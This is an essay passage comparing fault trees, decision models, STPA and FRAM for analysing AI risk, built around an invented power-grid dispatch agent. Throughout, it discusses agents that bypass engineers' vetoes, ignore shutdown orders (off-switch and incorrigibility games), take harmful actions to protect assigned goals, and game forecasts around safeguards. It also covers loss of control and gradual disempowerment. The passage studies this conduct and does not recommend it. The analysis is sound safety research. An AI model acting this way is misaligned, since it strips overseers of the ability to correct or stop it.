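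Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who waits for a day when the chance of success is high. For the grid, a check might miss 5% of dangerous plans on nine days out of ten and 55% on the tenth, perhaps because of maintenance. Its average miss rate is 10%, but an agent that can recognise the tenth day, and whose score makes waiting worthwhile, faces a miss rate of 55%.

Ezell replied that the article merely repackaged limitations he and his colleagues had already identified. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that he had refuted none of their technical examples.

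DHS had a stronger argument about the alternatives. A model in which terrorists always choose the most damaging attack assumes that they know which attack that is. Biological attacks have many complicated steps, and DHS noted that even the US government, after a decade of modelling the consequences, could not always predict the outcome. The model therefore describes the worst case, and a realistic one would base terrorists' choices on the consequences they expect.

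This objection is weaker for the grid agent, which is designed to predict the score of each plan and compares many plans every five minutes. Its predictions may still be wrong, especially about conditions it has never encountered. Unlike the terrorists, the agent also does not seek a blackout. The committee's attacker-defender models assume that the attacker wants to maximise what the defender wants to minimise, and according to its report, the defender does better if the attacker wants something else. An analyst who models the agent as a saboteur would therefore tend to overstate the danger, but could badly understate it by treating the agent's choices as chance.

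Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues derive probabilities from expert judgement without asking experts for them directly. In their method, adversarial risk analysis, experts make several simpler judgements about an opponent, and a model of the opponent's reasoning converts these into a probability for each action. For the grid agent, the analyst would ask what the score rewards, which plans the agent can compare and what it can predict about the checks, then use the answers to calculate the chance of a dangerous plan.

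## Modelling the AI system as a decision-maker

This kind of calculation derives the agent's harmful action from its goal. In a fault tree, the analyst has to supply the probability that a dangerous plan scores better than any safe one. If the model includes the scoring rule, the analyst can calculate that probability, then change the rule and see what the agent would do instead.

### What the agent has reason to influence

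A causal influence diagram shows what an agent's decision can affect and what the agent is trying to achieve. It has three kinds of nodes:

- A **decision node** is a choice the agent makes.
- A **utility node** is a quantity the agent tries to maximise.
- A **chance node** is any other variable, such as the weather or the load on a line.

An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, except that an arrow into a decision means the agent knows that variable when it decides. Barrett and Baum's influence diagram showed the effects of human decisions, but here the AI system makes the decision.

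Analysts traditionally drew influence diagrams to help people make good decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) instead uses them to predict how AI systems trained to pursue a given objective will behave. In this framework, an agent has an incentive to influence a variable if its decision would still change its expected utility when that variable is the only thing the decision can affect.

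Their test uses only the arrows. If no path leads from the decision to the variable and on to the utility, the agent has no such incentive, whatever the numbers are. If there is such a path, the incentive exists for some numbers, but perhaps not for the real ones.

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may gain by changing what the user thinks. For instance, emotional users might click more predictably. The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would no longer affect the reward, but the system would still have an incentive to pick posts the user likes.

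The grid agent's diagram has these paths:

```
Dispatch plan -> total imports -> district outages
              -> recorded outage minutes (utility)

Dispatch plan -> total imports -> spare line capacity
              -> region-wide blackout

Demand -> district outages -> recorded outage minutes (utility)

Demand -> region-wide blackout
```

The agent decides every five minutes, but the test allows only one decision, so "dispatch plan" here means the agent's whole rule for choosing plans.

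| Variable | Can the agent affect it? | Does it affect the score? | Possible incentive to influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | No | Yes | No |
| Total imports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| District outages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spare line capacity | Yes | No | No |
| Region-wide blackout | Yes | No | No |

The "no" in the last row is a concern because the agent has no reason to prevent a blackout, even though it has no reason to cause one. The test deliberately excludes side effects, and Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal policy may affect a variable in the same way without any incentive to do so. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a similar condition for intention, under which an agent causes an outcome intentionally only if the outcome helps it gain utility. By that definition, the grid agent blacks out the region unintentionally.

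An analyst who looks only for incentives to do harm would therefore judge this agent safe. Analysts also have to search the diagram for things that people value and the agent can affect, but that have no path to the score.

The problem would get worse if the utility stopped recording district outages during a region-wide emergency. This would add an arrow from the blackout to recorded outage minutes. On an afternoon when the agent would otherwise have to cut off one district after another, a blackout would now improve its score. The basic event "the score leaves out region-wide blackouts" is true with or without this change, so a fault tree that stops at that event would not distinguish an agent that is indifferent to blackouts from one that may gain from them.

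To draw the diagram, the analyst has to know which variables affect which. Everitt and colleagues think this is often manageable because the designers choose much of the structure themselves. The diagram does not show how strong an incentive is, so the analyst also needs numbers to find out whether the agent would act on it.

### The off-switch game

Suppose an engineer can veto the agent's plans, but the agent can bypass the engineer. In a fault tree, "the agent bypasses the engineer" would probably be a basic event with an estimated probability. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead derives this event from the agent's beliefs.

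In their game, an agent can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human either allows the action or switches the agent off. The agent wants whatever is good for the human but is unsure what that is. Say that a plan to increase imports is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that the engineer knows which:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
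|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the plan and wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the engineer will stop the plan only if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

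The agent defers because a veto is evidence about the plan. If the engineer approved 60% of plans at random, waiting would be worth 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, and the agent would do better to switch itself off.

Suppose the agent is certain that the plan is worth +10, because its score leaves out blackouts. It has also learned that the engineer vetoes 40% of such plans. It counts every veto as a mistake, so it values waiting at 0.6 × 10 = 6 and acting at 10, and it acts. The true expected value of acting is still −2, so the bypass leaves the utility 8 worse off on average than waiting would. Nothing in the agent is broken, since it calculated correctly from its beliefs and chose the option it valued more.

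The agent's reason to bypass the engineer depends on the vetoes it expects. If it were certain of +10 but expected the engineer to approve every good plan, it would also value waiting at 10 and would be indifferent between waiting and bypassing the engineer.

Designers can make an agent too unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent with more doubt than the evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

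### When the human or the agent is mistaken

Real engineers make mistakes. Suppose the engineer gives the wrong answer at some fixed rate, whether the plan is good or bad, and the agent knows the rate. The agent's willingness to wait then depends heavily on its confidence in the plan:

| Agent's probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Waiting is best if the engineer's error rate is below |
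|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2.0% |
| 100% | 10 | Never strictly best |

The more certain an agent is, the better an engineer must be for the agent to defer to them. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which an assistant is 90% confident that its user wants a certain hotel, and the possible gains far exceed the possible losses. The assistant will book without asking if the error rate in the user's answers is even slightly above 1.2%.

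Neth concludes from this that designers now have to give the agent the right initial beliefs about what people want. That may be just as hard as writing down the right goal, which the game was supposed to spare them from doing. Neth also questions whether agents will always value information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it.

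An AI system is sometimes right to bypass a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that when people make mistakes, a robot with an accurate model of them can do better by inferring what they want than by obeying every order. But the paper finds that a robot whose model omits something people care about obeys less than it should. The grid agent's model omits blackouts, so vetoes meant to prevent them look like errors to the agent.

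*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that uncertainty about human preferences does not protect an agent from errors elsewhere in its design. In its game, the agent is unsure of one number describing what the human wants, but in 10% of cases a programming error has also reversed a sign in the agent's reward formula. The agent doesn't know that this error is possible. In half of the cases with the error, the agent ignores the order to shut down and causes a loss of 50. These losses reduce the game's expected value by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which is more than the largest possible gain of 2, so the human's expected payoff is negative whatever orders they give.

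If the designers hard-code the agent to shut down when told to, the human can get an expected value of 0.9. But if the agent can avoid the situation where the button works, the loss returns. Carey therefore argues for a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified module rather than on the agent's beliefs. The simple device that limits the grid's imports works on the same principle.

Even a correct goal and a faultless human do not guarantee deference if each side knows something the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that deletes files for a user. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is of the legacy or modern type. The four combinations are equally likely:

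| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best response is to allow the code on version 2.0 only, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The assistant would not need to bypass the user if it could tell them which code it has. However, Garber and colleagues show that two partial remedies, giving the human more information and allowing limited communication, can each make the best assistant defer less often.

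An investigator who finds that an agent bypassed its operator therefore can't infer that the agent had the wrong goal. The agent may have been overconfident, rightly doubted the operator, or had information the operator lacked.

### Uncertainty about the agent's goal

When the analyst knows neither the agent's goals nor its beliefs, the adversarial risk analysis of Ríos Insua and colleagues can still give a probability for each action. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*. The analyst assigns probabilities to the agent's possible goals and beliefs, draws a combination at random, and works out which action would be best for an agent with that combination. After many draws, the estimated probability of each action is the share of draws in which it was best.

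The grid needs only a few combinations, so the analyst can do the calculation by hand. Suppose that on a hot afternoon, heavy imports would avoid 20 recorded outage minutes but carry a 2% chance of a blackout. The analyst has two doubts about an agent with a revised score:

- There is a 10% chance that its goal still ignores blackouts. Otherwise, it counts one as 3,000 outage minutes.
- There is a 20% chance that it puts the risk of a blackout at 0.2% instead of 2%, whatever its goal.

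An agent that ignores blackouts will import heavily. One that counts them and knows the true risk expects heavy imports to lose 0.02 × 3,000 = 60 minutes and gain 20, so it will keep a margin. One that counts them but underestimates the risk expects to lose only 6 minutes, so it will also import heavily. The probability of heavy imports is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and the probability of a blackout that afternoon is 0.28 × 0.02 = 0.0056.

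That is nearly three times the 0.002 the analyst would get by considering only the case where the agent has the wrong goal. Most of the risk in this example comes from an agent that has the right goal but misjudges the danger.

Despite its name, the method doesn't require the other party to be hostile, so it suits an agent that is merely indifferent to blackouts. It also doesn't assume that each side knows what the other believes, an assumption of classical game theory that Banks and colleagues criticise. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies the method to threats from inside an organisation, where the defender likewise has to reason about someone who already has access.

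Banks and colleagues admit that the method takes a lot of work. If the agent predicts how the engineer will respond to its plans, the analyst has to model those predictions, and perhaps also what the agent thinks the engineer believes about it. The analyst may also be wrong about how the other party decides, which Banks and colleagues call "concept uncertainty" and distinguish from uncertainty about goals and from chance.

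### What the analyst has to supply

All these models need a candidate goal, a list of possible actions and an assumption about how well the agent chooses among them. A fault tree formally needs none of these, but an analyst who estimates the probability that an agent will bypass a safeguard is probably guessing at each.

Stating the goal lets other people dispute it, but it doesn't ensure that the analyst has thought of the right one. The calculation above leaves out the possibility that the agent gains from a blackout, and no number of random draws would reveal it.

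The list of actions has a similar gap. In Carey's game, hard-coding works until the agent has a route around the button. An analyst who leaves that route out of the model will conclude that the button is enough. This is a serious weakness when the agent searches through more plans than any analyst could list. The analyst can partly compensate by describing actions by their effects, such as "any plan that imports more than 2,000 megawatts".

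The assumption about how well the agent chooses is reasonable for the grid agent, because the utility built it as an optimizer. It is much less reasonable for agents based on language models, which are not designed to maximise one stated quantity when they run.

### Whether language models pursue stable goals

A model that fails at a task may lack the skill or may not be using it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by testing each skill alone and calculating how well the model would do on the whole task if it used its skills fully. They then define

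goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skills − random result)

For example, random choices might give a tower 15 centimetres high, and full use of the model's skills might give one of 18. If the model built a tower of 17, its goal-directedness would be 2/3. The tasks involved measuring blocks with an unreliable instrument and building towers from them. Most of the eight models, tested in spring 2025, scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Their scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Today's models are far more capable, so the scores are out of date, but an analyst could use the same measure on a current agent.

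Asking a model what it prefers is a poor way to find its goal. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. Rankings fitted separately to each model and type of outcome predicted an average of 94% of the choices held back for testing. The models then did writing tasks in which a sponsor would supposedly fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. AI judges who did not know the promised outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers instead urged the models to do well, the judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time.

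This suggests that a language-model agent's instructions are a better candidate for its goal than its stated preferences are. But the experiment measured only writing quality, and did not test whether a model would take a harmful action to get an outcome it prefers.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested harmful actions directly on Qwen2.5-32B, an older and fairly small model. In each case, the model could preserve its assigned goal only by doing a specified harm. When it had to answer with a single letter, it behaved somewhat like the agents in the decision models. The importance it gave the goal and the severity it gave the harm together explained 56% of the variation in cases held back from the fitting.

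The model's actions depended much more on the setting than one would expect if it had a stable goal. In a simulated mailbox, it took the harmful action in 45% of runs when the prompt stated that this was the only way to save the goal. The rate fell to 25% when the model had to infer this from messages that were already open, and to 3% when it also had to find the messages.

The 3% figure is low partly because the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it in 84% of those runs. In the rest, it took the harmful action roughly one time in six. A more capable model that reached a decision every time and split the same way would take the harmful action in about 17% of runs.

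Behaviour can also be a poor guide to what an agent knows. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents moving through simple worlds described in text often represented their situation and the value of their options more reliably than they acted on them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that, in similar tests, an agent handled intermediate goals well but was distracted by irrelevant objects that resembled goals.

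An inconsistent agent might still load the lines too heavily by mistake, so it is not necessarily safer. Its behaviour is also harder to predict from its score, and the analyst should include that uncertainty in the model. If the utility replaced its optimizer with a language model, it could test whether the agent pursues its score consistently by simulating the same hot afternoon with several different scores. If the agent imports less whenever the score counts blackouts, however the engineers word the instructions, the analyst can reasonably treat its goal as a parameter. If the wording matters more than the score, the utility would learn more from the simulations than from calculating what a rational agent would do.

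## Analysing unsafe control instead of failures

An analyst who models an AI system as a decision-maker has to propose a goal for it before calculating anything. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson offers as an alternative to fault trees, the analyst first works out which commands would be dangerous, and in which situations, and then asks why anyone or anything would give them. An analyst who doesn't know that an AI agent has a wrong goal can therefore still notice that it might give a dangerous command.

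Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook divides the method into four steps. The analyst defines losses and hazards, draws the system's control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and explains how those actions could occur.

### Losses and hazards

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the invented grid, those people include the utility and its customers. They would probably name two losses, a regional power outage and damage to equipment.

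A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions in its surroundings. It has to be something that the designers or operators can influence. At a nuclear plant, for example, Leveson and Thomas count a release of radioactive material as a hazard, but not the wind that carries it towards a city. By the same reasoning, hot weather is not a hazard of the grid, but these states are:

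| Hazard | State of the grid | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | Imports exceed what the remaining lines could carry if one dropped out | The region loses power |
| Overload | A line carries more than its limit | The region loses power, or equipment suffers damage |
| Shortfall | Supply is below demand | The region loses power |

None of these descriptions mentions a broken part. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep components out of the list, because naming them this early makes it easy to overlook other causes. They also rule out the word "unsafe", because "the aircraft is in an unsafe state" gives no information. The "unsafe goals" in Barrett and Baum's fault tree would break this rule.

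The agent usually imports at least 2,850 megawatts, more than the 2,000 that two lines can carry. It therefore keeps the grid in a hazardous state on ordinary days, long before the blackout.

An analyst could still miss this. The people who forgot the dispatchers' margin when they specified the agent might forget it again and list only overloaded lines, which would make the agent's plans look harmless. Thinking about the worst conditions makes this mistake less likely, because the loss of a line is an obvious possibility. Comparing the list of losses with the score would also show that a region-wide blackout is on the list but doesn't affect the score.

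### The control structure

A control structure shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. Commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards:

```
Utility staff
 |   commands:  the score, operating limits, shutdown
 |   feedback:  recorded outage minutes,
 |              register of emergencies
 |
Dispatch agent
 |   commands:  import level, output of local stations
 |   feedback:  demand, load on each line,
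 |              lines in service
 |
Grid (lines, relays, local stations, districts)
```

The agent is in the middle because the utility controls it and it controls the grid. "Shutdown" in the diagram means only that the staff can order a shutdown. Leveson and Thomas stress that a control structure does not imply that commands are obeyed, so it can include an AI system that might ignore its operators.

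Drawing the structure alone can expose a flaw, such as a controller that lacks the information it needs. Here, the utility's staff are responsible for limits on imports, but they have no measure of how much reserve the lines have left. They see outage minutes, which improve as the reserve disappears, and a register of emergencies, which has no entries to show the danger until after a blackout.

### Unsafe control actions

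An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in some context because the controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or applies it for the wrong duration. Leveson and Thomas write that these four types are provably complete, so every unsafe command belongs to one of them. The analyst goes through the types for each command in the structure. For the agent's import level, the results might include:

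| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The agent does not lower imports when rising demand has pushed them above 2,000 megawatts | No reserve |
| Given | The agent sets imports above 2,000 megawatts while three lines are in service | No reserve |
| Mistimed | The agent lowers imports before the local stations have made up the difference | Shortfall |
| Wrong duration | The agent keeps imports at 2,000 megawatts after a line has dropped out | No reserve |

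Whether a command is safe depends on the context. Importing 2,000 megawatts is acceptable with three lines in service, but with only two, the loss of either would leave 2,000 megawatts on a line built for 1,000. In general, the limit in megawatts is 1,000 × (lines in service − 1).

The table can be incomplete even if the list of types is complete, because the analyst still has to think of the contexts. An analyst who never considers a line out of service will not write the last row.

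STPA is a worst-case method, so an analyst may not drop an entry because it seems unlikely or because a safeguard should stop it. The analyst needs to know only that demand could jump, whereas the fault tree for the blackout needed an event for the jump and eventually a probability.

### Loss scenarios and beliefs

In the last step, the analyst explains why a controller might give each unsafe command. Part of the explanation often lies in the controller's process model, which is its representation of what it controls. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes. The wheel-speed signal may briefly fall to zero while the anti-skid function is operating. If the brake controller infers that the aircraft has stopped, it will not brake, even though the aircraft is still rolling down the runway.

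The handbook lists four general reasons for an unsafe command. Each could explain why the agent's imports leave no reserve:

- **The controller fails.** The agent's computer stops working, and its last instruction stays in force while conditions change.
- **Another controller sends a bad command.** The utility's staff order the agent to raise imports so that no district loses power during an election.
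- **The process model is wrong.** The agent expects lower demand than there is, so the lines carry more than it planned.
- **The control algorithm is inadequate.** The score leaves out region-wide blackouts, so a plan without any reserve gets the best score.

The analyst also considers good commands that the equipment does not carry out, such as when a local station fails to start after being ordered to. STPA therefore covers ordinary failures as well.

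In the invented blackout, the agent's process model may have been entirely accurate. The agent could have known each line's limit, when the relays would trip and where the load would go next, and still left no reserve. Better information would not have changed its plan, because a blackout didn't lower its score. The utility's staff, however, wrongly believed that fewer outage minutes meant a more reliable grid.

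The analyst then turns the findings into safety constraints, which are conditions that the system must meet. Two follow from this analysis:

1. Measured imports must not exceed 1,000 megawatts × (lines in service − 1).
2. If they do exceed that limit, something other than the agent must detect this and bring them back down within a set time.

The word "measured" is necessary because the lines carry whatever demand the local stations do not meet. A plan based on a low forecast could respect a limit on planned imports and still overload the lines. The agent would have a reason to prefer such a plan, because keeping to the real limit on a hot afternoon may mean cutting off districts, which adds to the outage minutes counted against it. For the same reason, the second constraint does not rely on the agent. Leveson and Thomas advise against writing a particular solution into a constraint, so the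 engineers can choose a simple limiting device or something else.

### Whether STPA represents a wrong goal

The handbook does not list a wrong goal among the causes of unsafe commands. The nearest entry is a flawed control algorithm, which is broad enough to cover a mistyped formula, a missing procedure and a badly chosen score. Writing "the agent's goal is wrong" under that entry explains no more than writing it as a basic event in a fault tree.

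An adaptation of the method to AI deals with goals explicitly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) goes through a simple control structure part by part and lists ways an AI system could make human control ineffective. (The first author is Steve Barrett, not the Anthony Barrett who worked with Baum.) In one entry, the AI's goals differ from those its designers intended, and it complies with commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals.

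The same wrong goal appears in two places in their analysis. One is the human controller's process model, where people believe the AI pursues one goal when the reward favours another, and the tests don't distinguish between the two. The other is the process under control, where the AI acts on its own goal. Both descriptions can be true at once, and they suggest different remedies. Better tests would correct what people believe about the AI, but only changing its training or limiting what it can do would make it less dangerous.

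Barrett and colleagues also list a case in which an AI refuses a command because it understands the system's purpose better than the human does and sees that obeying would create a hazard. As in the off-switch games, disobedience alone doesn't prove that the AI's goal is wrong.

Barrett and colleagues' framework does not attempt to address alignment, and they leave open whether it applies to artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. They suggest that if such a system proved uncontrollable, drawing its control structure might at least help designers realise that they should not build it. The detailed analysis covers only humans controlling a system that contains an AI, and excludes AI systems that act as controllers. It would therefore apply to the utility's control of the agent but not to the agent's control of the grid. They found the framework straightforward to use on an imaginary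 intelligence agency whose AI monitors chats for bomb threats, but this is weak evidence of its value because they invented both the framework and the case.

STPA, then, mostly moves a wrong goal to another box. Its advantage is that its most useful result, the limit on imports, does not depend on that box. The limit is the same whether the agent exceeds it because of a bad score, a bad forecast or a software bug. A fault-tree analyst could reach the same limit, since "imports are too high for two lines to carry" was an event in the tree for the blackout, but would have to suspect high imports first. An STPA analyst routinely examines every command in the structure.

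STPA is weaker when the agent searches over plans. The analyst considers commands one at a time, in contexts the analyst has listed, while the agent compares thousands of plans that each combine many commands. A constraint blocks one route to a better score, but no step in STPA requires the analyst to work out which route the agent would take next. For security problems, Leveson and Thomas have analysts ask how an adversary could cause each flaw. An analyst could ask the same about the agent, but answering well would require a model of what the agent gains, which the decision models provide.

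### Loss of control at an AI developer

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write the company's own code. It defines "loss of control" as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, check, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

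They considered fault trees but rejected them. They say the method traces bad outcomes to the failure of individual parts, so it misses dangerous interactions, and that it assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They also decided against estimating probabilities, because there is no established way to break loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of how AI systems are inclined to behave are still immature.

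The first reason, like Leveson's criticism, applies more to a common use of fault trees than to the method itself. The lack of data is a reason not to put numbers in a tree, but analysts can still draw one. The point about triggering events is a more serious objection.

A related method, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is for analysing documents that describe how a system is supposed to work. Carlucci and colleagues compiled such a description from AI companies' published safety frameworks, other public material and the law, and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The documents covered technical safeguards in much more detail than who was responsible for them. For instance, they described rules that software enforces but not who keeps the rules up to date. They also identified someone with authority to extend an AI system's use, but nobody with authority to cut it back.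 Companies may well have such people without mentioning them in public.

The researchers used STPA to examine the hazard that a company's safeguards no longer match the abilities of its AI. In one unsafe control action, the oversight team stops an AI agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. This could happen because the decision procedure is slow or the warning arrives late, even if all the people and equipment do what they are supposed to do. A fault-tree analyst could enter the late stop order as a command fault.

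Most of these findings concern the organisation and would apply whatever the AI's goal was. A late shutdown, for example, is dangerous whether the agent has a wrong goal or has made a mistake. The findings are therefore useful to a company that cannot inspect its AI's goals, but they are little help in estimating how likely the AI is to do harm. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public material and did not confirm that any of the hazards exist at a real company. They also used a language model to propose loss scenarios, and they present the results as candidates, not a complete list.

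### Harm from ordinary variation

The third method they used was the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which an analyst traces harm to ordinary variation in everyday work. The analyst describes the work as a set of functions, such as forecasting demand or reviewing code. Each function has up to six aspects:

- what starts it or what it transforms
- what it produces
- what must be true before it begins
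- what it uses up
- what regulates it
- how time limits it

The output of one function may start, supply or regulate another, so variation in one can spread to others. The analyst looks for harm that could arise when several functions vary at once, each within its acceptable range.

Suppose human dispatchers plan to import 1,900 megawatts on a hot afternoon. The demand forecast is 50 megawatts too low, a local station starts late and leaves a gap of 40, and a meter reads 20 too low. Each error is too small for anyone to call it a failure, and any one alone would keep imports below 2,000 megawatts, but together they raise imports to 2,010.

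Carlucci and colleagues modelled the AI company with six functions and found four patterns of this kind. In one, the people who set policy gradually relax several safeguards under the same pressure to work faster, so safeguards meant to back each other up weaken together. A fault-tree analyst would recognise this as a shared cause. In another, a company replaces its AI model overnight while its monitoring is still adjusted to the old one. In the other two, reviewers may come to judge an AI's work by standards that earlier AI work has shaped, or by the AI's own explanation of it.

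FRAM is meant for work that the analyst has observed, but the researchers had only public descriptions of how the work is supposed to go. They also had to set aside the method's usual assumption that technology varies little, because AI agents vary a lot.

FRAM's most important limit for analysing a misaligned optimizer, which Carlucci and colleagues state themselves, is its assumption that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions and that nobody is optimizing against the safeguards. In an ordinary control room, forecasts are too high about as often as too low, so the errors often cancel. But if the grid agent can choose between forecasts, and low ones help it avoid outage minutes, it may choose a low one every time. An analyst who treated these choices as ordinary variation would underestimate the danger.

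### Losses that build up gradually

Some losses may have no triggering event. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described one in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). As Barrett and colleagues summarise it, humanity loses power very gradually as society depends more and more on AI. This could happen over years without any AI system suddenly seizing control.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a slow path that does have a trigger. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken society until a modest shock triggers a collapse it can't recover from. A fault tree can represent the end of this path with an AND gate over "society has become fragile" and "a shock occurs", but most of the analysis would involve explaining how society became fragile.

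Gradual disempowerment is harder to represent, and a small version of it could happen at the utility. Suppose that 20 dispatchers could run the grid by hand when the agent took over, and that it takes eight to cover every shift. Two leave each year, and the utility sees no reason to replace them. After six years there are eight left, which is just enough, but after seven there are six, and the utility can no longer switch the agent off for long, even though no single event stands out.

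An analyst can still draw a fault tree for this, with "fewer than eight people can dispatch the grid by hand" as the top event. Somebody has to choose the threshold, which is easy for a staffing rota but much harder for a society's influence over its future.

A deeper difficulty is that the causes may form a loop. With fewer dispatchers, the utility practises manual control less often, so it relies more on the agent and has even less reason to hire. A fault tree places an event's causes below it, so an event cannot be one of its own causes. The analyst could split the process into years, but the tree would grow quickly and the loop would be hard to see.

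STPA represents loops better than fault trees do, because its commands and feedback already form a loop. An analyst of the grid could write "the utility does not train new dispatchers when fewer than ten remain" as an unsafe control action, because the utility is in charge of hiring. For society as a whole, the controller is unclear, and Barrett and colleagues list systems without a single controller among the cases they have not fully addressed. FRAM suits slow drift better than either method, but an analyst would have to observe the drift while it was happening.

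### Comparisons with fault trees

Leveson and Thomas write that in all of the many comparisons with fault trees and other traditional methods, STPA found every cause that the other methods found and many more, while taking much less time and money. Other evidence is more mixed.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with fault trees and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list the ways each part can fail and what would follow. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The task was to find safety requirements for the software. The averages were:

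| Measure | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of types of requirement covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The groups using STPA found nearly twice as many requirements as those using fault trees and took about a third longer, so they found more per minute. They came close to the two-hour limit, so they might have found more with extra time.

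The experiment has several weaknesses as a test of the methods. Each average comes from only three group sessions, and few of the students had any background in safety analysis. The first measure counts the requirements each group listed, not how many important ones it missed. The types of requirement came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may favour STPA. Finding software requirements is also close to STPA's purpose, and the students did not have to estimate a probability or compare two designs. The results support the claim that beginners find more software problems with STPA, but not the claim that it saves them time.

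In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) compared an FMEA of a forward collision avoidance system with an earlier STPA analysis of the same system, and concluded that the two methods produced similar results. The study did not include fault trees, but it is evidence against the claim that STPA always finds many more causes.

Professionals have been more enthusiastic. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project in which about 20 specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration and experts from NASA, the European and Brazilian regulators and the UN's aviation agency applied STPA to real systems that had already gone through a standard safety assessment. They learned only afterwards which problems had appeared in service. They found real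 flaws that the earlier teams had missed, and most believed that STPA would catch the automation problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current methods.

Hiding the answers until the end was good design. But a second look at any system may find something new, and no group repeated the standard analysis for comparison. The view about the 737 MAX is an opinion about accidents whose causes were already well known. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors.

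### Different analysts and missing priorities

Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts who applied STPA using the same documents would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to make such judgements open to inspection rather than remove them.

In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested whether analysts using STPA or either of two other systems methods agreed with their own earlier results and with a reference analysis. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and accuracy. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and Stanton also compared experts with each other. The 30 experts used three methods for investigating past accidents,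 including CAST, a companion to STPA. Agreement was again weak to moderate, although CAST did better than the other two.

None of these methods was a fault tree, so the results do not show that STPA is less consistent than fault trees. They do show that a long list of hazards is not necessarily accurate. They also make it hard to learn much from studies with few analysts. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme), STPA matched a benchmark analysis better than FRAM and two other methods did. But a different analyst applied each method, so STPA may have done best because its analyst was the most skilled.

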